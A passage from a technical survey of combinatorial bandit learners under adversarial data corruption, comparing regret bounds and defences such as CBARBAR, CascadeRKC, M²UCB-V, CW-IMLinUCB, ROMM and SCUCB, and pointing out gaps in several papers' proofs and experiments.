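Without an attack, CBARBAR's regret is 12 times that of the regularised method, but at the largest budget the two are about equal. Each unit of budget adds about 1.5 to the regularised method's regret and 1.1 to CBARBAR's. The attacks followed simple rules, so stronger ones might raise regret more. CBARBAR also ran with settings that the theorem does not cover, including the smaller λ and estimates that used observations from all super arms.

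With 100 items, 30 million rounds and means of 0.8 and 0.2, CBARBAR finished in 15 minutes. Xu and Li stopped the regularised method after 12 hours. For this case, Δ is 0.6, and with C = 30,000 the two bounds without their constants are

- CBARBAR: 30,000 + 3² · 100 · 17.2²/0.6 ≈ 475,000;
- regularised method: 30,000 + 3 · 100 · 17.2/0.6 ≈ 39,000.

CBARBAR's measured regret was 170,748. The bounds show how regret scales but do not predict its size. With the explicit constants from the proof by Zimmert and colleagues, the leading term of their bound for fixed-size sets is about 3.6 million even without an attack.

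### Low regret on attackable instances

Version 1 of the two-route example has a positive attackability gap, so an action-aware attacker can steer any low-regret learner, including CBARBAR, to the slower route Q with a small budget. Yet CBARBAR's regret is of order C plus a logarithmic term. These results are compatible because, as with ordinary bandits, the budget is defined differently in each.

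An action-blind attacker has to hide route A's advantage of 0.3 in every round. It uses the least budget by raising A's cost by 0.1 and lowering the cost of each of Q's edges by 0.1. The two largest changes sum to 0.2, so a million rounds require a budget of 200,000. The learner then loses 300,000, or 1.5 times the budget, which is consistent with the bound.

An action-aware attacker reports a cost of 1 for A only when the learner drives it. With λ = 12 and the published epoch schedule, CBARBAR drives A about 1,100 times in each of the later epochs. By a rough count, the attacker needs fewer than 20,000 changed outcomes to keep the learner on Q for the rest of a million rounds, and the learner again loses almost 300,000. Against CUCB, the attacker needed only about 520 changes, because CUCB explores less. Xu and Li's corruption measure also includes the rounds in which the learner drives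 Q, which brings the total for the same attack to about 500,000.

CBARBAR's guarantee therefore protects against an outsider who submits false data without knowing what the learner will choose, but not against someone who can edit the log afterwards.

### Guarantees against an action-aware attacker

Under the negative-gap condition, CUCB already has regret of order C + log T on a fixed instance, even though the attacker sees each choice. On other instances, the learner must either know the budget in advance or accept more regret when nobody attacks.

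If C is known, we can adapt the widened confidence intervals of the single-arm learners to CUCB. CUCB adds C/N_i, the most that tampering can shift an average of N_i observations, to its usual bonus. This keeps every optimistic value above the true mean with high probability. When the learner plays a super arm, it then loses at most twice the sum of the widened bonuses of its items. For each base arm, the added parts sum to at most

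2C(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T) ≤ 2C(1 + ln T).

With m base arms, T rounds and an attack budget of C, the total regret is of order √(mdT log T) + mC log T. The derivation assumes additive rewards and an exact oracle, but not a unique best super arm. For 100 items and 30 million rounds, the second term allows about 3,600 in regret per unit of budget, so the guarantee is far weaker than those against action-blind attackers.

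The table compares the guarantees for true regret, omitting constant factors. All assume additive rewards except the one for plain CUCB, which also covers other monotone and smooth rewards.

| Learner | Budget per round | Attacker moves | Order of regret | Further assumptions | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBARBAR (Xu and Li) | sum of the d largest changes | before the draw | C + d²m log²T/Δ | exact oracle that can also require a given item | about m log T oracle calls |
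| Regularised method (Zimmert and colleagues) | sum of the d largest changes | before the draw | C + dm log T/Δ | unique best super arm | one convex program per round |
| Hybrid method (Ito) | largest single change | before the draw | dC + dm log T/Δ + m² | unique best super arm | one convex program per round |
| CUCB with widened bonuses | sum of the observed changes | after the draw | mC log T + √(mdT log T) | known C, exact oracle | one oracle call per round |
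| Plain CUCB | number or total size of observed changes | after the draw | C + log T for a fixed instance | negative-gap condition, exact oracle | one oracle call per round |

### How much regret is unavoidable?

No learner can avoid regret of order C, even against an action-blind attacker. Suppose the learner chooses between two separate sets of d items, and every item in one set is better by ε than those in the other. The attacker lowers the rewards of the better items by ε, so the sets look identical. This uses dε of the budget per round, so the attack can last C/(dε) rounds. Because the learner cannot tell which set is better, in at least one of the two cases it plays the inferior set at least half the time. It loses dε in each of those rounds, for a total of at least C/2. CBARBAR and the regularised method therefore have the best possible dependence on C, up to a constant factor.

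If the budget counts only the largest change, as Ito's does, the same attack uses ε of the budget per round and lasts d times as long. The unavoidable regret is then dC/2, so the factor d in the table is necessary.

An action-aware attacker can cause a larger loss. Ordinary bandits are a special case of combinatorial ones, so the lower bound of order mC from Wang and colleagues still applies when super arms can be single items. For larger sets, the same argument works with m/d separate blocks of d items, where the items in one block are worth ε each and all the others are worth nothing. The attacker can hide the valuable block C/(dε) times. The learner has to try about half of the blocks that many times each, losing dε per try, so its total loss is about mC/(2d).

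For three of 100 items, this is about 17 per unit of budget, compared with the 3,600 that the widened bonuses allow. Part of the difference arises because the learner widens each base arm's bonus to cover the possibility that the attacker spent the entire budget on that arm. A learner that accounted for the shared budget across a whole super arm could use smaller bonuses, but its oracle would have to optimise something other than a simple sum.

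## Which defences exist for rankings, influence campaigns and self-interested arms?

The methods in the previous section that limit regret to about the size of the attack budget do not cover ranked lists or influence campaigns, so researchers have built separate defences for these. Those methods do cover spanning trees and similar families, but a method that uses the structure of these families is simpler and faster. In another variant, the base arms themselves are the attackers, and each inflates its own results to be chosen more often. Plain CUCB withstands this weaker kind of tampering.

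### Rankings under fake clicks

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies lists of d items, chosen from m, that users read from the top until their first click. The budget C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any displayed item, so falsifying a whole page uses no more of the budget than falsifying one click.

Their basic learner bars an item from slot k once k other items are clearly better. If the total amount of tampering, C, is known, CascadeRKC runs two copies of this learner. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals. The slow copy runs in a random 1/C of the rounds, so it receives about one unit of tampering on average, and slightly wider intervals are enough to protect it. Whenever the slow copy bars an item, the fast copy bars it too.

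An attacker can fool the fast copy, but only until the slow copy has about 18 log(8mT/δ)/Δ² observations of the inferior item, where δ is the allowed probability of error and Δ is the item's gap to the weakest item in the best list. The fast copy runs about C times as often, so the inferior item can appear about C times as often as well. The regret bound therefore multiplies C by 1/Δ. For an unknown C, CascadeRAC runs about log T copies, each half as often as the one before. Its regret is of order

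Σ_i d · (mC log(mT/δ) + log T) · log(mT/δ)/Δ_i,

summed over the items outside the best list.

In the published protocol, the attacker sees the list before it tampers with the feedback, but the proof assumes it cannot target the rounds in which the slow copy runs. Once the copies have ruled out different items, the list can reveal which copy is running. If the bound held against an attacker who sees the list first, it would also contradict an earlier result for lists of one item, that no learner with logarithmic regret can withstand every logarithmic budget of an action-aware attacker. The guarantee therefore holds only if the attacker commits to its corruption before the learner draws a copy.

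*Online Learning to Rank under Corruption* (Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues, 2025) replaces elimination with an estimate of click rates that is meant to filter out false clicks. Its learner, M²UCB-V, splits an item's observations at random into blocks, takes the median of each block (1 if most users clicked, 0 otherwise) and averages the medians. This average differs from the click rate. If 40% of users click, for example, a block of five has a majority of clicks only 31.7% of the time. The learner therefore computes the click rate that would produce the observed average, adds a confidence bonus and displays the top d items. When C is unknown, it runs copies built for budgets of 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that perform worse.

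The stated regret is of order mC + m log T/Δ, where Δ is now the smallest such gap. The budget C is not multiplied by 1/Δ. Ignoring constants and logarithms, with 500 items, ten slots and gaps of 0.1, each unit of budget adds 500 to this bound and 24.5 million to CascadeRAC's.

However, the bound fails for the algorithm as printed when gaps are small. Suppose the list has one slot, the two items have click rates of 0.50 and 0.45, and the learner knows that C is 10,000. The learner starts by collecting 10C observations of each item. The attacker erases 10,000 of the roughly 50,000 clicks on the better item, so its click rate appears to be 0.40. Using medians does not help, because erasing one click can change the median of a block with three clicks out of five. The bonus does not account for C and, with moderate constants, is already far below 0.05. The learner therefore settles on the worse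 item and loses 0.05 per round for the rest of the run. Adding C/N to the bonus after N observations, as the widened version of CUCB does, would prevent this failure.

Large blocks also make items with low click rates hard to tell apart. The analysis requires blocks of more than 15 ln N observations, which is over 100 when N is 1,000. With a click rate of 0.3, fewer than one such block in 10,000 has a majority of clicks, so items with rates of 0.1 and 0.3 both produce an average of almost exactly 0. The proof sketch treats the resulting loss of precision as a constant, although it grows with N.

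### What the ranking experiments measured

Both papers report regret but not how often an attacker's item reached the page. Xie and colleagues used 500 artificial items, five slots and a million rounds, as well as data from MovieLens, Yelp and the search engine Yandex. Their attacker erased clicks on everything except the least attractive item, either in the first 10% of rounds or in bursts of the same total length spread over the run. The table shows regret in thousands, averaged over ten runs, with two of the conventional learners for comparison. The Ranked Bandits Algorithm is designed for data without fixed distributions.

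| Learner | Artificial items, bursts | Artificial items, early attack | MovieLens, bursts | MovieLens, early attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC | 2.5 | 68.9 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| CascadeRAC | 4.9 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| UCB for the cascade model | 23.3 | 134.5 | 208.5 | 114.8 |
| Ranked Bandits Algorithm | 31.3 | 81.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |

On the artificial items, an early attack raises CascadeRKC's regret 28-fold, because the learner is still deciding which items to bar. In Xie and colleagues' figures, CascadeRKC has about a ninth of the regret of the best conventional learner when the attack comes in bursts, but only 15% less regret than that learner when the attack comes early. This contradicts their statement that their methods' advantage is even larger under early attacks.

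Ghaffari and colleagues compared learners over 40,000 rounds, with ten slots and about 500 restaurants, films or musicians. The attacker inverted every observed click in the first 0% to 25% of rounds. M²UCB-V had the lowest regret on restaurants and films at all corruption levels of 5% and above. On musicians, CascadeRAC was slightly ahead at 20% and above, although it was the worst method without an attack. A learner from Ito's best-of-both-worlds family, whose guarantee does not cover ranked lists, did very well on clean data but was the worst once corruption exceeded 5%. An adaptation of CBARBAR to ranked lists, with regret of order dC + d²m log²T/Δ, recovered late because it updates only at the end of each epoch.

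These runs do not test the theorem, because the printed algorithm begins with 10mC rounds of forced exploration. With 500 items and a corruption level of 5%, that is 10 million rounds. Even a version set for a corruption budget of 8 would use all 40,000 rounds of the run for forced exploration.

### Influence campaigns with malicious users

In *Online Influence Maximization with Semi-Bandit Feedback under Corruptions* (Cheng, Nourani-Koliji and Maghsudi, 2024), some users occasionally change how persuasive they are. An influencer might praise a product in a way that puts followers off. Each link e has a known vector of n features, x_e, and normally succeeds with probability x_e · θ, where θ is unknown. In round t, a malicious user u shifts the probabilities of all its outgoing links by c_{u,t}. The shift changes both the campaign's actual results and the logged data, but the paper measures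 regret with the original probabilities. C is the largest total shift by any one user, so twenty malicious users can each shift probabilities by a total of up to C.

The learner, CW-IMLinUCB, estimates θ by regression and gives less weight to observations of unfamiliar links. Let w_e be its uncertainty about link e, which shrinks as it observes links with similar features. An observation of e receives weight min{1, λ/w_e}, for a chosen constant λ. A false shift of size c in that observation can move the estimate for another link g by at most about

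(λ/w_e) · w_e · w_g · c = λ w_g c.

The uncertainty about e cancels, so the attacker gains nothing by aiming at links the learner hardly knows. With ordinary regression, Cheng and colleagues note, the regret bound would contain a term of order C√T. Weighting reduces the dependence on T in that term to a logarithm. For m links, the worst-case regret is of order

Lnm√T + Lnm²C,

up to logarithmic factors, measured against the lenient benchmark for approximate oracles.

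The bound is too large to be informative at the scale of the experiments. The largest network tested, part of Facebook, has 300 users, 2,046 links and 25 features. L can be as large as 300, in which case each unit of budget adds about 31 billion to the bound, but a campaign can reach at most 300 people per round.

The weights also depend on an assumed budget. If the true budget is larger, the guarantee becomes linear in T. Assuming a budget of √T covers all smaller budgets and keeps the bound at order √T for a fixed network.

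In a network of ten people, the unprotected version of the learner had lower regret when the malicious user had no outgoing links and so could do no damage, but the protected version did better when that user could influence others. On the Facebook network, with 20 seeds and 20 malicious users active for 1,000 rounds, CW-IMLinUCB had the lowest regret of all methods. Adding the same weights to two other influence learners made them worse.

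### Spanning trees and other matroids

A matroid is a family of sets for which a greedy choice is optimal. The learner sorts the items by value, goes down the list and adds each item that keeps the set in the family. Spanning trees and fixed-size sets can both be chosen this way. *Robust Matroid Bandit Optimization*, by Tao, Cheng and colleagues, presents ROMM, a method that replaces each item's average with a robust estimate, adds a bonus and chooses greedily. One such estimate is the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values before averaging.

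The greedy structure helps in three ways.

- *Computation:* each round needs one sort and a check of which items fit together, instead of a convex program.
- *Bias:* tampering leaves an error that more data cannot remove. The allowance for it is the same for every item, so it does not affect the order and ROMM can leave it out.
- *Accuracy:* the proof matches each wrongly chosen item with one optimal item that it displaces. The learner therefore has to estimate values only to within about the gap Δ, whereas CBARBAR needs about Δ/d. This avoids CBARBAR's factor of d².

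The attacker may replace a share ε of each item's outcomes with any numbers, so the total tampering allowed grows with T. If ε is below roughly Δ/(σ√log T), where σ measures the noise and Δ is the smallest gap, regret is of order Σ_i σ² log T/Δ_i, as with clean data. For larger ε, up to about 1/4, the bound gains a term of order dσεT√log T. Tao and colleagues prove that a loss of order dεT is unavoidable on some instances, because the attacker can make items whose means differ by about ε look identical.

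This is consistent with the earlier result that an action-aware attacker can steer a low-regret learner to a bad tree with few changes. That attack falsifies every observation of certain links, which the assumption about ε is meant to rule out. But the printed condition divides the number of changed outcomes by the number of rounds, while the proof requires dividing by the number of observed outcomes. If an item is observed in 1% of rounds, the printed condition with ε = 0.01 would allow the attacker to falsify every observation of it.

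The experiment ran for only 250 rounds. In each, the learner picked one item from each of three groups of three, and false outcomes were plus or minus 100 million. Regret levelled off for ε up to 0.001 and grew almost linearly for ε of 0.01 and above, which Tao and colleagues take as confirmation of the threshold. At ε = 0.0001, though, only about one run in 13 would contain a false outcome among the values the learner observed. The median was the best-performing robust estimate, but the outcomes followed a symmetric bell curve, whereas with clicks the median is 0 for any item with a click rate below one half.

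### Arms that promote themselves

On a crowdsourcing platform, workers may misreport their results to get more tasks. *Combinatorial Bandits under Strategic Manipulations* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a setting where each base arm i can raise its own reported outcome whenever the learner plays it, by at most B_i in total. Arms in the best set have a budget of zero, and no arm can lower another's outcome.

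Their learner, SCUCB, knows the largest budget, B_max, and adds B_max/N to CUCB's usual bonus for an arm with N observations. With an exact oracle, its regret is at most

mD · [ (8B_max x + 6 log T)/x² + π²/3 + 1 ],

where D is the largest loss from one inferior choice and x is the estimation error below which the learner cannot mistake an inferior set for the best one. For additive rewards, x is the smallest suboptimality gap divided by d. On a fixed instance, regret is therefore of order m log T + mB_max.

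Plain CUCB achieves the same order without knowing B_max. Because outcomes can only be raised, the optimistic values of the best set stay above the true ones. CUCB can choose an inferior set only while the estimates for that set's arms are too high, and arm i's false gains add at most B_i/N to its average. Repeating the proof without the extra bonus replaces 8B_max with 2B_max.

The same calculation also covers a wrong assumed budget, for which Dong and colleagues give no theorem. If SCUCB assumes a budget of B′, the term 8B_max becomes 2(B_max + B′). Assuming too high a budget adds exploration, while assuming too low a budget does no harm unless someone can also lower the best arms' outcomes. In that case, the learner may stop trying those arms, which can lead to linear regret.

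Self-promotion takes a large budget because the learner keeps observing the arm that promotes itself. An arm that is worse by Δ has to raise its rewards by a total of about ΔN to be played N times, once N is much larger than log T/Δ². In the earlier example with means of 0.9 and 0.5, the weaker arm would need a budget of about 388,000 to be played in 970,000 of a million rounds, whereas an attacker who could lower the better arm's rewards needed at most 15,000. Dong and colleagues prove that, against an ordinary UCB learner, an arm needs a budget of more than order k to get more than order k plays, provided k is at least of order log T. They state, without a separate proof, that this extends to CUCB when the arms in a set collude.

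They also conjecture that no learner can avoid regret proportional to B_max. This is true for ordinary bandits. Suppose one of m noiseless arms is better by Δ, and each of the others adds Δ to its reported rewards until its budget B runs out. Each inferior arm then looks identical to the best one until the learner has played it B/Δ times, which adds B to the regret. On average the learner has to use up the budgets of about half the inferior arms, so its regret is about mB/2.

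In simulations where the learner picked two of 20 arms in each of 5,000 rounds, SCUCB's regret was 31% below CUCB's at B_max = 70 and 8% below at 130. Both learners used bonuses scaled down by a tuned factor, so the argument for plain CUCB does not apply to them. SCUCB's extra term may make up for the exploration lost through this scaling. The other tests gave mixed results.

- *Crowdsourcing:* with 284 workers labelling Amazon reviews, SCUCB had the lowest regret in all six settings, but its advantage over CUCB was between 0.03% and 2.3%.
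- *Influence:* on an artificial network of 16 people with two seeds, SCUCB reached 7.44 people on average, compared with 5.46 for CUCB. On 100 users of the website Digg with 20 seeds, the figures were 26.14 and 25.32.
- *Recommendation:* the learner chose one cluster of films per round, so this was an ordinary bandit. SCUCB earned the most in seven of nine settings and plain UCB in the other two.

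### Learners that share observations

A false report can also spread between learners. *Adversarial Attacks on Cooperative Multi-agent Bandits* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies several UCB learners that each play one arm per round and share all their observations. An attacker can steer all of them to a target arm by tampering with a single learner's rewards. The total corruption is of order m log T, regardless of the number of learners.

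This changes when the learners can play different sets of arms. Suppose three arms have means 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Learner 1 can play all three, while learner 2 can play only the first two. The attacker wants learner 1 to play the third arm. Zuo and colleagues prove that the attacker's budget has to grow in proportion to T, because learner 2 keeps playing the first two arms and passing on true observations of them.

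We get the same answer from the attackability gap if we treat the learners' joint choice as a super arm. Suppose the target is for learner 1 to play the third arm and learner 2 the second, which earns them 1.2 together. They would earn 1.4 if both played the second arm, and the attacker cannot hide this because the target also uses that arm, so the gap is −0.2. If the target has learner 2 play the first arm instead, the gap is −0.4. If both learners could play all three arms and the target were for both to play the third, the gap would be +0.5.

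An attacker who only wants to cause regret faces a similar limit. A small amount of corruption cannot mislead two learners at once if removing both learners' best arms would leave one of them with nothing to play. Zuo and colleagues give a greedy algorithm that looks for the largest group of learners without such conflicts, and an attack on that group that uses corruption of order m log T.

Several defences adapt the epoch-based learner of Gupta and colleagues for learners that cooperate. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) protects learners that communicate only with their neighbours, even when some members of the network send false information. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) comes closest to the combinatorial problem. It extends one method to fixed-size sets and, separately, to cooperating learners. The guarantee for Gupta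 and colleagues' learner assumes an action-blind attacker, whereas the attacker of Zuo and colleagues is action-aware.
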